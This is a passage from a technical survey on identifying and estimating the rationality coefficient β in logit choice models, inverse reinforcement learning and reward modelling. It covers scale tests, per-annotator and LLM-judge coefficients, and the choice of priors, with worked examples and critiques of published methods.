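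The proof treats β as known and the same for all agents. If β were unknown but still shared, the scale of the rewards couldn't be determined, but altruism levels could, because they are ratios of rewards. The assumption that β is shared matters more, because differences in β bias the altruism estimates. Suppose that in a one-step choice, a partner's β is twice the agent's. Assuming that both have the agent's β makes the partner's reward, inferred from the partner's own choices, look twice as large as it is, so an altruism level of 1 would be estimated as 0.5.

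In simulated three-player games, the best method had an altruism error of 0.024 when it observed several groups and 0.352 when it observed one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The method was not given β and averaged over a prior for it. But all the simulated agents shared one β, so the experiment did not test groups in which some members choose more carefully than others.

### Pooling data sets with different amounts of noise

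Market researchers had the same problem when they compared surveys. Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the errors, so coefficients from two surveys are not directly comparable.

The test that bears their names allows for this. It assumes that both data sets have the same θ and estimates the ratio of their coefficients, m = β₂ / β₁:

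1. Fit w separately to each data set, and add the two maximum log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one w to both data sets together, multiplied by m in the second. For a given m, this only requires multiplying the second data set's features by m and running an ordinary logistic regression on everything. Keep the m that fits best.
3. Compare the two results. The separate fits use 2d numbers and the joint fit uses d + 1. If θ really is the same, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom.
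4. If the drop is small enough to accept a common θ, set m to 1 and test, with one degree of freedom, whether the noise is the same as well.

The first data set is the two-feature data, with 88 and 73 choices out of 100 for the option with more of each feature. A hypothetical second data set has 73 and 62. Its scaled weights are (0.99, 0.49), almost exactly half the first set's (1.99, 0.99). Forcing the weights to be proportional lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.01, and the estimate of m is 0.50. Setting m to 1 lowers it by 5.0, far more than the cut-off of 1.92. So the test accepts a common θ and rejects equal noise.

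Changing the 62 to 73 makes the second group's weights (0.99, 0.99), so these people seem to care equally about the two features. Forcing the two groups' weights to be proportional lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.35, so the test still accepts a common θ, with m = 0.65. Setting m to 1 lowers the log-likelihood by a further 2.3, so the test again rejects equal noise. A researcher following the steps would report that the second group is about a third less consistent, although both groups responded to feature 2 in the same way. With 150 comparisons per feature and the same frequencies, the test would have rejected the common θ. Passing the test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two groups share a reward.

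When the weights really are proportional, no sample is large enough to show whether the second group is noisier or just cares less.

The researcher can let some feature weights differ between groups and assume that the rest are the same. One shared weight is enough to estimate m, and two are enough to test the assumption. The estimate then depends on which weights the researcher chose to share.

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach*, applied the same idea within a single survey to test for fatigue and for the effects of ranking several options. To measure fatigue, one can treat early and late answers as two data sets and estimate the ratio of their coefficients. This assumes that people's preferences stay the same during the survey, which is more plausible over half an hour than between two groups of different people. It also assumes that people don't start to care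 less about the survey.

Economists have gone further and given each person in a population their own scale. Some researchers argue that much of the variation in people's weights is a "pure scale effect", in which all of a person's weights are scaled up or down together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* responds by combining this effect with ordinary variation in tastes and comparing the combined model with each simpler one on ten data sets. Pure scale variation is testable because it requires everyone's w to be a multiple of one vector.

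In the combined model, the split between scale and taste depends on the assumed shapes of the distributions, because any population of scaled weights can also be described by giving everyone β = 1 and their own θ. Hess and Rose examine the same question, starting from the finding that people facing similar choices often have different preferences. If so, part of any estimated variation in scale may be variation in taste.

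### IRLEED: a shared reward with individual errors

Beliaev and Pedarsani assume that demonstrators share a reward only approximately. In their method, IRLEED (Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators), demonstrator i has a coefficient βᵢ and follows the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward weights and εᵢ is that person's error. Someone who carefully pursues the wrong goal has a high βᵢ and a large εᵢ, while someone who pursues the right goal erratically has a low βᵢ and a small εᵢ.

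The joint log-likelihood adds up all the demonstrated trajectories τ of all the demonstrators:

L(θ, ε, β) = Σᵢ Σ log P(τ | θ, εᵢ, βᵢ)

The choice probabilities come from the soft planner with entropy weight 1/βᵢ. Write Δᵢ for the feature totals in person i's demonstrations minus the totals expected under the model. The gradients are

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ βᵢ Δᵢ

∂L/∂εᵢ = βᵢ Δᵢ

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + εᵢ) · Δᵢ.

The shared reward shifts to fit all the demonstrators' behaviour, with more weight on the more consistent demonstrators. Each person's error shifts to fit only that person's behaviour. Each person's coefficient follows the earlier rule for β, applied to that person's own mistaken reward.

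The likelihood depends on person i only through their scaled weights, uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). So one can pick any θ at all and any positive βᵢ, and set

εᵢ = uᵢ / βᵢ − θ,

and the fit is exactly the same. For N demonstrators there are d + Nd + N unknowns, but the demonstrations determine only Nd numbers, which leaves d + N of them free. This is worse than giving everyone a separate reward and coefficient, which leaves N free.

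For example, suppose two demonstrators have u₁ = (2, 1) and u₂ = (1, 1). The true reward could be (2, 1), with both people having β = 1 and the second undervaluing feature 1. It could also be (1, 1), with the first person overvaluing feature 1. Or it could be (2, 1), with the first person having β = 10 and an error of (−1.8, −0.9), which would mean they choose very carefully but underestimate both features tenfold. More demonstrations from the same two people would not show which explanation is right.

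Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge part of this. They prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but they call it a "non-unique" maximiser and don't guarantee that their method recovers it. They also warn that the model could learn a shared reward of zero and put everything into the errors. The same algebra also leaves every βᵢ undetermined.

#### What selects the answer

The likelihood does not determine a single answer, so the result depends on the training procedure. In the gridworld experiments, the program updates θ until it converges, then updates the errors and coefficients, and runs this cycle twice. The order matters because θ accounts for as much of the behaviour as one shared reward can before the errors are updated. The learning rates are 0.05 for β, 0.1 for ε and 0.2 for θ.

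The learning rates affect the estimate of βᵢ. While θ stays fixed, small gradient steps at the paper's rates leave ‖θ + εᵢ‖² − 2βᵢ² unchanged, where 2 is ε's learning rate divided by β's. Suppose θ has converged to a length of 2, βᵢ starts at 1, εᵢ starts at zero, and the person's uᵢ has length 4. If the search runs until it fits the demonstrations, βᵢ ends at 1.54. With equal learning rates it would end at 1.66, and if β learned ten times as fast as ε, at 1.93. All three fit the demonstrations equally well. The result also depends on the starting values of β and ε. For the gridworld, the paper states starting values only for the ordinary IRL program it uses for comparison.

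The larger experiments replace θ and εᵢ with neural networks and penalise the squared size of the errors. This discourages the program from explaining everything by individual errors, but it doesn't fix the scale. Multiplying every βᵢ by 10 and dividing θ and every εᵢ by 10 leaves the likelihood unchanged and makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. As written, the penalised objective has no best solution, because it always improves as the coefficients grow and the rewards shrink. The paper's general objective also penalises the product of βᵢ and the person's reward, but the same rescaling leaves that product unchanged, so this penalty doesn't fix the scale either.

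Fixing the length of θ at 1 would solve the problem in the linear version. With a very light penalty on the errors, the best βᵢ is the length of uᵢ divided by the cosine of the angle between uᵢ and θ, as long as that angle is below 90 degrees. In the example above, θ points halfway between u₁ and u₂, about 9 degrees from each, and the coefficients are 2.27 and 1.43. These values depend on the assumption that errors are small and on who else is in the data set, since a third demonstrator would pull θ to one side and change both coefficients.

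In practice, training stops long before the coefficients diverge. In the simulated control tasks, the error networks learn at a tenth of the main network's rate, and the program multiplies their output by 0.01. In the Atari experiments, it doesn't update the errors and coefficients for the first 300,000 of a million steps. These settings keep the errors small early in training, so the estimates of βᵢ depend on the settings as well as the demonstrations.

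#### What the experiments measured

In the gridworld, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated groups of five demonstrators, with 40 trajectories from each demonstrator. They tested 121 combinations of noise and error, with 100 random seeds per combination. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The gain increased with the demonstrators' errors, especially when the demonstrators chose consistently. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the error terms.

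The next experiments compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the algorithm it builds on, in two simulated control problems. A score of 1 means the learned policy matched the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators were both noisy and mistaken, IRLEED scored 1.55 in Cartpole and 1.28 in Lunar Lander, against 0.97 and 0.68 for IQ. When they were noisy but had the right reward, so only the coefficients could help, IRLEED scored 1.00 in Cartpole and IQ scored 0.92. The methods were about equal with clean demonstrations.

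The Atari experiments combined recordings of an expert program with recordings of human players, whose screenshots differed in colour and timing. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for IQ. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned better than IQ from a mixture of good, mediocre and poor demonstrations, though neither method did as well with the mixture as with the good demonstrations alone.

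All these scores measure how well the learned policy performs. None of the experiments compares an estimated βᵢ with the coefficient that generated the demonstrations. The scores are good evidence that letting demonstrators differ improves the policy, but they can't show that IRLEED measures anyone's rationality, because very different values of βᵢ would give the same likelihood.

### Coefficients for individual annotators

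Companies that train language models collect comparisons from many annotators, some of whom are experts and some of whom rush. The idea of giving each annotator a separate coefficient dates back to at least 2022, when, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) recounts, Daniels-Koch and Freedman modelled rationality as varying with an annotator's expertise. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists several other papers that use such a coefficient, but objects that one number per person cannot describe someone who is reliable on some subjects and not on others.

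Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, note that some earlier papers treated annotators' coefficients as known. Known coefficients are an anchor in themselves. Liu, Lu and Sun estimate them instead, as a function of an annotator's characteristics x:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

Here the researcher chooses the functions ψ₀ and ψ, and the weights γ are unknown. The anchor is the weight on ψ₀, which is fixed at exactly 1. If ψ₀ is the constant 1 and x is years of experience, a beginner has β = 1 by definition, which sets the unit of reward. Suppose the estimate is β = 1 + 0.5x. If the researcher instead counts years beyond the second, someone with two years of experience has β = 1 by definition. The same observed choices then give β = 1 + 0.25(x − 2), and every reward doubles.

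β and the reward can be told apart only if ψ₀ is not zero everywhere. Liu and colleagues state that this condition is sufficient, but it is not. If ψ₀ is a weighted sum of the functions in ψ, γ can offset the fixed weight on ψ₀, which leaves the scale undetermined. A later assumption in the paper, about the information left for estimating θ when γ is also unknown, rules out this case. The printed update formulas also omit ψ₀, which is probably a mistake, because without it nothing in the procedure would fix the scale.

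The likelihood is well behaved in either θ or γ when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates gradient steps on the two. The proof that it converges to the true values requires a starting point close enough to them. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 95% to 96% of the time.

In these simulations, the fixed term ψ₀ that serves as the anchor also determines the signs of the coefficients and the reward. The model allows negative coefficients for annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer, and half of the simulated annotators have one. Reversing the sign of every coefficient and of the whole reward changes no choice probability, so comparisons alone can't show which half tends to prefer the better answer.

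Some annotators are language models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, rank language models by having other models compare their answers. Each ranked model has a score and each judge has a coefficient. They prove that the comparisons determine the scores up to a shift and a scaling, and the coefficients up to the inverse scaling, which matches the count for a shared reward. They fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the coefficients to sum to zero, so the geometric mean of the coefficients is 1.

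In a panel of eight judges, the estimates ran from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.511 for a Kimi model. The ratio between them, about 76, has a definite meaning within the model, but the value 3.511 depends on which judges are in the panel. Dropping the DeepSeek judge and keeping all the other ratios the same would lower Kimi's coefficient to 2.26, because the weak judge had been pulling the average logarithm down. In another data set, a judge with a coefficient near zero made the computation unstable and was excluded. A judge who answers at random has a coefficient of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so this anchor works badly for the judges that the method is meant to detect.

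The anchor also affects comparisons of precision. Xu and colleagues report that in a ranking of 20 chatbots, estimating the judges' coefficients narrowed the average confidence interval from 0.278 to 0.264, but the two sets of scores are in different units. The scores span 1.93 when all judges count equally and 1.31 when the coefficients are estimated, so relative to that span the intervals widened from 14% to 20%. The ranking doesn't depend on the unit, and its rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996 when the coefficients were estimated.

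A high coefficient means that a judge agrees decisively with the panel's overall ranking. Xu and colleagues caution that it does not measure whether the judge is correct. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the judge with the strongest preference for length may look the most reliable.

One way to check the coefficients is to compare them with an outside measure of quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates a coefficient for each judge without correct labels. It reports a correlation of 0.72 between the coefficients and how well each judge's ranking matched human ratings of summaries. This check needs no anchor, because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

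Separate estimates for each rater are noisy when each rater gives few answers. *PEBS* (2026) pulls each rater's calibration, a slope and an offset, towards those of the other raters. When one rater compares two answers, the offset cancels and only the slope remains, which acts as β. Pulling the slopes towards their average makes the ratios between them less noisy, but an average estimated from the same comparisons can't determine the reward's scale.

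*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and lets β depend on the responses being compared. If β could take any positive value for each pair, it could account for any strength of preference, and the comparisons would show only which response was better. Such a method therefore has to set β using information other than the comparisons themselves.

Extra labels can provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model to estimate both the average and the variance of each response's reward, to allow for disagreement between people. It adds two coarse anchor labels to the comparisons to make the average and variance identifiable, and reports that the method still works with half of the anchor data.

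## Choosing a prior for the coefficient

A Bayesian estimate needs priors on both β and the reward. If both priors are proper, meaning that each has a total probability of one, they always give some answer. When an anchor fixes the unit of reward, the priors matter less as choices accumulate. Without an anchor, choices determine only the scaled weights w = βθ, and how the posterior divides w between β and θ depends only on the priors.

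### The posterior without an anchor

Suppose a researcher gives β the prior density p(β), gives the k reward weights an independent prior density p_θ(θ), and then collects so many choices that w has a single possible value. For each β, the reward weights must equal w/β, so the posterior is

p(β | w) ∝ p(β) × p_θ(w/β) × β^(−k).

The last factor comes from the change of variables. For a given β, w is θ stretched by β in k directions, which spreads the same probability over a volume β^k times as large. The formula doesn't include the number of choices, so more choices make the estimate of w more precise but can't narrow β beyond this distribution.

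In the two-feature example, w was (1.99, 0.99). If each reward weight has a standard normal prior and β has a Gamma(1,1) prior, whose density is exp(−β), the posterior median of β is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.6. This interval already assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons would not change it.

With many features, the interval for β can look narrow. A vector of 50 standard normal weights nearly always has a length close to 7, so the prior on θ almost fixes the size of the reward. If w has length 10 and the prior on β is broad, the posterior gives β ≈ 1.4, accurate to about 10%. Doubling the standard deviation of the prior on θ changes the estimate to β ≈ 0.7, with the same relative accuracy, and fits the choices equally well. To check whether the value of β came from the prior on θ, a researcher can rerun the analysis with a wider one and see whether β falls by the same factor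 that the prior widens.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind, with a normal prior on the reward weights and a temperature α, which is 1/β. The formula for updating the weights contains the prior variance divided by α, but α also affects the choice probabilities in that formula. If the prior mean is zero, the fitted behaviour depends on the prior's standard deviation divided by α. Halving both the standard deviation and α therefore halves every estimated reward but doesn't change the predicted choices. Vuorio and colleagues note that as α approaches zero, arbitrarily small differences in reward can explain the expert's behaviour. After inference, they set the unit by rescaling the rewards to a known range.

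If the anchor requires θ to have length 1, β equals the length of w, and the data can determine it. The prior then has less effect as the number of comparisons grows. With 100 comparisons per feature, a Gamma(1,1) prior moves the best-fitting β in the two-feature example from 2.23 to 2.14. With 1,000 comparisons per feature and the same frequencies, it would move β only to 2.22.

### Where flat priors fail

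A researcher who wants the prior to have little influence on the estimate may give every positive β the same prior density. This prior is improper because it integrates to infinity, but the posterior can still be proper if the likelihood falls fast enough as β grows. The likelihood does so for the two-feature data but not under separation.

In the earlier example, the person gave ten answers, five about each feature, and always picked the option with more of that feature. Suppose every direction of θ has the same prior probability. A quarter of the directions have two positive weights and make all ten answers optimal, so the likelihood, averaged over directions, approaches 1/4 as β grows. The area under that curve is infinite, so a flat prior on β gives no posterior. Cutting the prior off at some maximum gives a posterior, but the maximum then determines the estimate. The posterior mean of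 β is about 28 with a maximum of 50 and about 255 with a maximum of 500.

A flat prior on log β gives a posterior that can't be normalized, whatever the data. The prior's density is proportional to 1/β, so it gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as the range from 1 to 10. As β approaches 0, the model approaches random choice, and the likelihood approaches a positive constant, which is (1/2)^n for n comparisons between two options. The posterior is therefore roughly proportional to 1/β near zero, and the area under that curve is infinite.

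Suppose a person chooses ten times between two options whose rewards are known to differ by one unit, and picks the better one eight times. The best estimate of β is 1.39. With a flat prior on log β that starts at β = 0.001, the posterior probability that β is below 0.1 is 28%. That probability rises to 49% if the prior starts at one millionth, and to 67% if it starts at one trillionth.

More data makes the problem harder to notice but does not remove it. For the 200 choices in the two-feature example, the likelihood at β = 0 is about 10^(−19) times its maximum, so a sampling program would almost certainly never visit the region near zero. Its output would look normal even though the posterior it is supposed to sample does not exist.

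Leaving the reward's scale free makes flat priors worse. If both β and θ have flat priors, the formula for p(β | w) reduces to β^(−k), whose integral near zero is infinite for any number of features. A proper prior on β and the reward avoids all these failures, because the probability of a set of choices can't exceed 1.

### Near zero and in the tail

Proper priors can still lead to different posteriors when data are scarce. The table compares five priors that all have a median of 1, again for ten choices between options one unit of reward apart. In one case the person picks the better option every time, and in the other only five times. The grid prior gives equal probability to 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.

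| Prior on β | Density at zero | Upper tail | Median after 10 right | P(β ≥ 10) after 10 right | Median after 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 1 | Highest there | Exponential | 3.1 | 0.5% | 0.34 |
| Gamma, shape 3 | Zero | Exponential | 1.9 | Under 0.1% | 0.61 |
| Log-normal, log scale SD 1 | Zero | Heaviest | 3.4 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Half-normal | Highest there | Lightest | 2.3 | Under 0.1% | 0.40 |
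| Grid | None below 0.1 | None above 10 | 10 | 60% | 0.3 |

The half-normal is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Like the Gamma with shape 1, it suits a study in which some people may choose at random. The log-normal and any Gamma with shape above 1 have zero density at β = 0, so they pull a random chooser's estimate upwards until there are enough data to outweigh the prior. A Gamma with shape below 1 has infinite density at zero, though it integrates to 1.

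The log-normal puts the most probability on very high values of β, which describe very consistent people. This helps if such people exist, but after a perfect score it also leaves a 5% chance that β is at least 10, which ten answers can't confirm or rule out. A grid makes the calculation easy because the program only adds up a few terms. Its end points need care, though, because after ten correct answers the largest value on the grid has the highest likelihood, and so the highest posterior probability, whatever that value is.

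### The prior hidden in the scaled weights

Researchers who estimate w directly often give each scaled weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This implies a prior on β even if they never write one down. Under the length rule, the density of β is

p(β) ∝ β^(k−1) exp(−β² / 2σ²).

The density of β includes a power of β because the set of vectors with length β gets larger as β increases. In two dimensions these vectors form a circle whose circumference is proportional to β, and in k dimensions they form a surface whose area is proportional to β^(k−1). The density peaks at σ√(k − 1), which is σ for two features, 3σ for ten and 7σ for fifty. The standard deviation of β stays near 0.7σ however many features there are.

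With 50 features, the probability that β is below 5σ is about one in a thousand. If σ = 1, the typical person under this prior has β = 7. When the features of two options differ by one unit in the direction of θ, that person picks the worse option about once in 1,100 choices. Setting σ = 1 therefore almost rules out careless people, even if the researcher meant it as a mild assumption about each weight.

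This is consistent with the earlier result that a ridge penalty, which corresponds to the same normal prior, lowers the estimate of β. The ridge estimate comes from maximising the density, and the prior density of w is highest at w = 0, which favours a low β. Averaging favours a β near 7σ because very little of the prior probability is near w = 0. With no data, maximising gives β = 0 and averaging gives about 7σ.

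Making σ smaller as features are added moves the peak back, but the prior still confines β to a band of about 10% around it. It is better to give β and the direction of θ separate priors. The prior density on w is then proportional to p(‖w‖) / ‖w‖^(k−1), where p is the desired prior for β.

Recent papers on Bayesian IRL usually put a prior on the reward alone. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) groups demonstrations by their experts' goals and draws each group's reward weights from a standard normal distribution. β is a separate number in the likelihood. With d features, the weights multiplied by β have a typical length of β√(d − 1) under this prior, so a β that suits five features may be much too high for fifty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also computes a posterior for the reward at a given β.

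*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li et al., 2023) lists the priors that earlier work has placed on rewards, including normal and Beta distributions. Its own method uses other tasks, where both the demonstrations and the rewards are known, to estimate how probable an action is under each reward. This estimate replaces the Boltzmann likelihood. The method needs no β because the training data show how closely experts follow a reward and what unit the reward is in. Like calibration, it assumes that the new expert behaves as the earlier ones did.

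### Gamma(1,1) and rewards between 0 and 1

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, estimated β together with the reward. They assumed that the demonstrator plans with Q*. They gave β a Gamma(1,1) prior and each state's reward an independent Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform between 0 and 1.

With many states, a uniform prior on bounded rewards nearly fixes their unit, which the bounds alone do not do. Among 50 numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the lowest is usually near 0 and the highest near 1. Suppose unlimited choices have determined every difference between the scaled rewards, and the largest difference is 4. The posterior 95% interval for β then runs from 4.02 to about 4.4 with 50 states, and from 4.1 to about 7.1 with five. The narrow interval is accurate if the true rewards are spread over the whole range. But if they all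 lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the true β is at least 20, and no amount of data would correct the interval.

#### The acceptance step

The joint posterior has no simple formula, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. At each step the program proposes a new reward and a new β, and either accepts them or keeps the current ones. If f is the density to be sampled and g is the density from which the proposals come, the probability of accepting a new pair x′ in place of the current pair x is the smaller of 1 and

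[f(x′) / g(x′)] / [f(x) / g(x)].

Here f is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The program draws its proposals from the prior, so g is the prior. The prior cancels, leaving the likelihood of the new pair divided by the likelihood of the current one.

The algorithm printed in the paper also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which removes the prior a second time. A program that followed the printed line would sample from a density proportional to the likelihood alone, as if the prior on β were flat. Dividing by the uniform reward prior has no effect because its density is 1, but the Gamma prior has density exp(−β). If β = 1 and β = 5 fit the demonstration equally well, the correct rule always accepts a proposed move from 5 to 1, while the printed rule accepts it with probability exp(−4), or about 2%. Under separation, the printed rule's target density would also be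 improper.

In practice the error would be limited, since 10,000 proposals from Gamma(1,1) seldom include a β above 10. The line may also be only a misprint, because the paper's discussion of related work gives an acceptance ratio for a competing method that correctly contains only likelihoods.

#### The experiments

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on simulated random decision problems and random mazes. In the decision problems, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. For each test, they generated 100 environments and had a Boltzmann demonstrator produce one trajectory in each. They ran the sampler for 10,000 draws and discarded the first 2,000. They also tried a version that inferred the sequence of rewards the demonstrator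 had received.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared these samplers with three earlier methods: Ng and Russell's linear program, which finds a reward that maximizes the gap between the best and second-best actions; MWAL, Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method; and Policy Walk, Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian method. They describe Policy Walk's likelihood as exp(β ΣQ*), without the usual division by the sum over actions. This expression keeps rising with β whenever the Q* values have a positive sum, so it could not be used to estimate β.

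The experiments measured policy loss, which is how far the best policy for the estimated reward fell short of the optimum under the true reward, summed over all starting states. The basic sampler's policies had a lower loss than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The version with inferred reward sequences had a loss between the basic sampler's and the demonstrator's. MWAL roughly matched the demonstrator, and the other earlier methods were often worse. Longer demonstrations helped the new samplers much more than the earlier methods.

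A program can outperform a noisy demonstrator by learning what the demonstrator was trying to do and doing it without the noise. But policy loss is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate of β is, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy. The paper does not compare the estimates of β with the values that generated the demonstrations.

### A separate coefficient for each task

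In the follow-up paper that introduced rewards summing to one, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf extended the model to several tasks. Each task has its own reward and β, and the β values all come from a common Gamma distribution whose two parameters are also unknown. When a task has few informative choices, its β can then be estimated partly from the values that are typical in the other tasks.

The rewards come from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior for non-negative numbers that sum to one. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf chose it over the earlier uniform prior to separate the reward from β, but the data still can't determine β because of the additive constant. In the earlier example with two states, the rewards (0, 1) with β = 4 and (0.3, 0.7) with β = 10 implied the same choices. With a uniform Dirichlet prior and a Gamma(1,1) prior on β, unlimited data give a posterior proportional to exp(−β)/β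 for all β of at least 4. Half of the probability lies between 4 and 4.6. If the person's β is 10, the posterior probability that β is at least 10 is about one in 900.

In the main experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf simulated random decision problems with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The demonstrators' coefficients ranged from 2 to 8. A single-task sampler, which used one reward for all the demonstrations, produced better policies than the demonstrators'. The multitask sampler did clearly better still, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-task sampler slowly got worse. These results are again policy losses, averaged over 100 runs, so they support modelling the tasks separately but don't test the estimates of β.

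#### A prior on how close to optimal the policy is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offer an alternative that has no β. The researcher specifies a prior on ε, the most that the person's policy can fall short of the best possible total reward from any starting state. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Infer a distribution over the person's policy directly from the observed actions, without using a reward.
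2. Draw a set of policies from that distribution.
3. For every drawn policy and every candidate reward, compute the policy's shortfall under that reward.
4. For each value of ε, keep the candidate rewards under which the shortfall is less than ε, and share the probability among them.
5. Average over ε and over the drawn policies.

It may be easier to say that an expert probably comes within 5% of the best result than to choose a distribution for β. In a problem with only five states and plenty of data, a method that puts its prior on the expert's performance consistently beat simple imitation, while a sampler for the Boltzmann version converged slowly. The difference was partly computational, because the first method draws policies directly from a distribution that already fits the data.

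The alternative still requires a fixed scale for the reward. Dividing a reward by ten divides every policy's shortfall by ten, and under a constant reward every policy is optimal. A prior that favours small values of ε therefore also favours small rewards, unless the researcher fixes the scale.

### Priors from earlier experiments

Psychologists estimate β in learning experiments with known payoffs, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The payoffs fix the reward's scale, but the researchers don't know what a participant expects from each option. The usual model starts every expectation at 0 and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new outcome. This fraction is called the learning rate. After a single win, the expectation equals the learning rate, so the next choice depends on β times the learning rate. Later outcomes help to separate β from the learning rate, but often only slightly.

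*Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models* (Gershman, 2016) proposed taking the prior from data. The researcher fits the model to an earlier group of people by maximum likelihood, summarises the estimates with a distribution, and uses it as the prior for new participants. According to *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (Spektor and Kellen, 2018), Gershman reported more reliable estimates and better predictions.

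Spektor and Kellen tested the idea on four learning models, using data from 166 people who had each made about 100 choices. They limited β to between 0 and 50. Most of the maximum-likelihood estimates were between 0 and 10, but there was a second peak at exactly 50, with almost nothing in between. One would expect a peak at the limit if the likelihood was still rising there, as it does under separation. An empirical prior built from these estimates would make values of β near 50 look common among people because the researchers set the limit at 50.

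They then simulated people with known parameters. The empirical priors did not systematically improve the recovery of those parameters, and a fully Bayesian version of the method, tested on choices between gambles, did not reliably improve it either. Spektor and Kellen attribute this to Gershman's priors restricting β and the learning rate separately, when the difficulty is that a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

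Better experiments helped more. The next table shows results for the simplest model, with flat priors between the limits. The second column is the share of variation in the true β that the estimates explained, and the third is the average width of the 95% interval as a share of the range from 0 to 50.

| Design | Variation in β explained | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | 52% | 67% |
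| 200 choices between two options | 62% | 58% |
| 100 choices among four options | 61% | 60% |
| 100 choices between two options, with the outcome of the unchosen option also shown | 64% | 58% |

Even with 2,000 choices, the intervals for β averaged about a third of the range. High values of β are hard to tell apart because they predict nearly the same behaviour. If the expected rewards of two options differ by 0.2, a person with β = 20 picks the better option 98% of the time, and one with β = 40 picks it 99.97% of the time.

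A hierarchical model estimates the distribution of β across people and each person's own β at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate earlier data set. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Reinforcement Learning* (van Geen and Gerraty, 2020) found that the hierarchical approach predicted new choices better than priors from separate data and used the data more efficiently. But better prediction doesn't guarantee a better estimate of β, because quite different pairs of β and learning rate can predict almost the same choices.

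An empirical prior also depends on the earlier experiment's unit of reward, so it is reasonable only if the payoffs in both experiments are on the same scale. *Sex difference in the weighting of expected uncertainty under chronic stress* (2021), for example, took its Gamma(2.8, 0.05) prior from quartiles that Suzuki and colleagues had published for a similar task.

A Gamma prior can also be misread, because some papers give its second number as a scale, which multiplies the mean, and others give it as a rate, which divides the mean. *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (2025) used a Gamma(3, 0.3) prior and limited β to between 0 and 50. The mean of that prior is 0.9 if 0.3 is a scale and 10 if it is a rate. R, the language of the study's optimisation package, uses a rate by default. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model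 constrained by gaze data* (2026) specifies a scale for its Gamma(2, 0.5) prior, so the mean is 1. That study models response times as well as choices and fixes the noise in the decision process at 0.1, so its coefficient is not in the same unit as an ordinary β.

*Modulation of value-based decision making behavior*, a 2020 study of rats, used a normal prior on β with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Unless the calculation excludes negative values, this prior gives a 16% probability that β is negative, which would mean that the animal favours the worse option.

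*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) applied a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10 to log β and called it uninformative. On β itself, this is a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and 95% of its probability between about 0.002 and 490. The study reported the peak of the posterior, but the location of a peak depends on the scale. This prior peaks at β = 1 when expressed as a density on log β, but at about β = 0.00005 when expressed as a density on β. With little data, two researchers using the same prior and the same observed choices can therefore report very different peaks if one maximises over β and the other over log β. The posterior median avoids this problem because it corresponds to the same β on either scale.

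## Averaging over the coefficient or fixing it at one value

A robot that serves a person needs to know the person's reward. It needs β only to judge how much each choice reveals about that reward. Most programs therefore pick one value of β and treat it as known. They could instead average over every value that is plausible given the person's choices, which can give a noticeably different estimate of the reward when the robot has observed only a few choices.

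### Four procedures

Write D for the observed choices. If β is known, the update that Jeon and colleagues give for a single choice extends to all of them:

P(r | D, β) ∝ P(r) × P(D | r, β).

A researcher who fixes β by assumption, say at 1 or at 50, computes this posterior once and ignores all uncertainty about β and any evidence about it in the choices.

A researcher who uses a plug-in estimate finds the β with the highest likelihood and then inserts it into the same formula. The value of β now depends on the choices, and the reward keeps its own uncertainty, but the result leaves out the remaining uncertainty about β.

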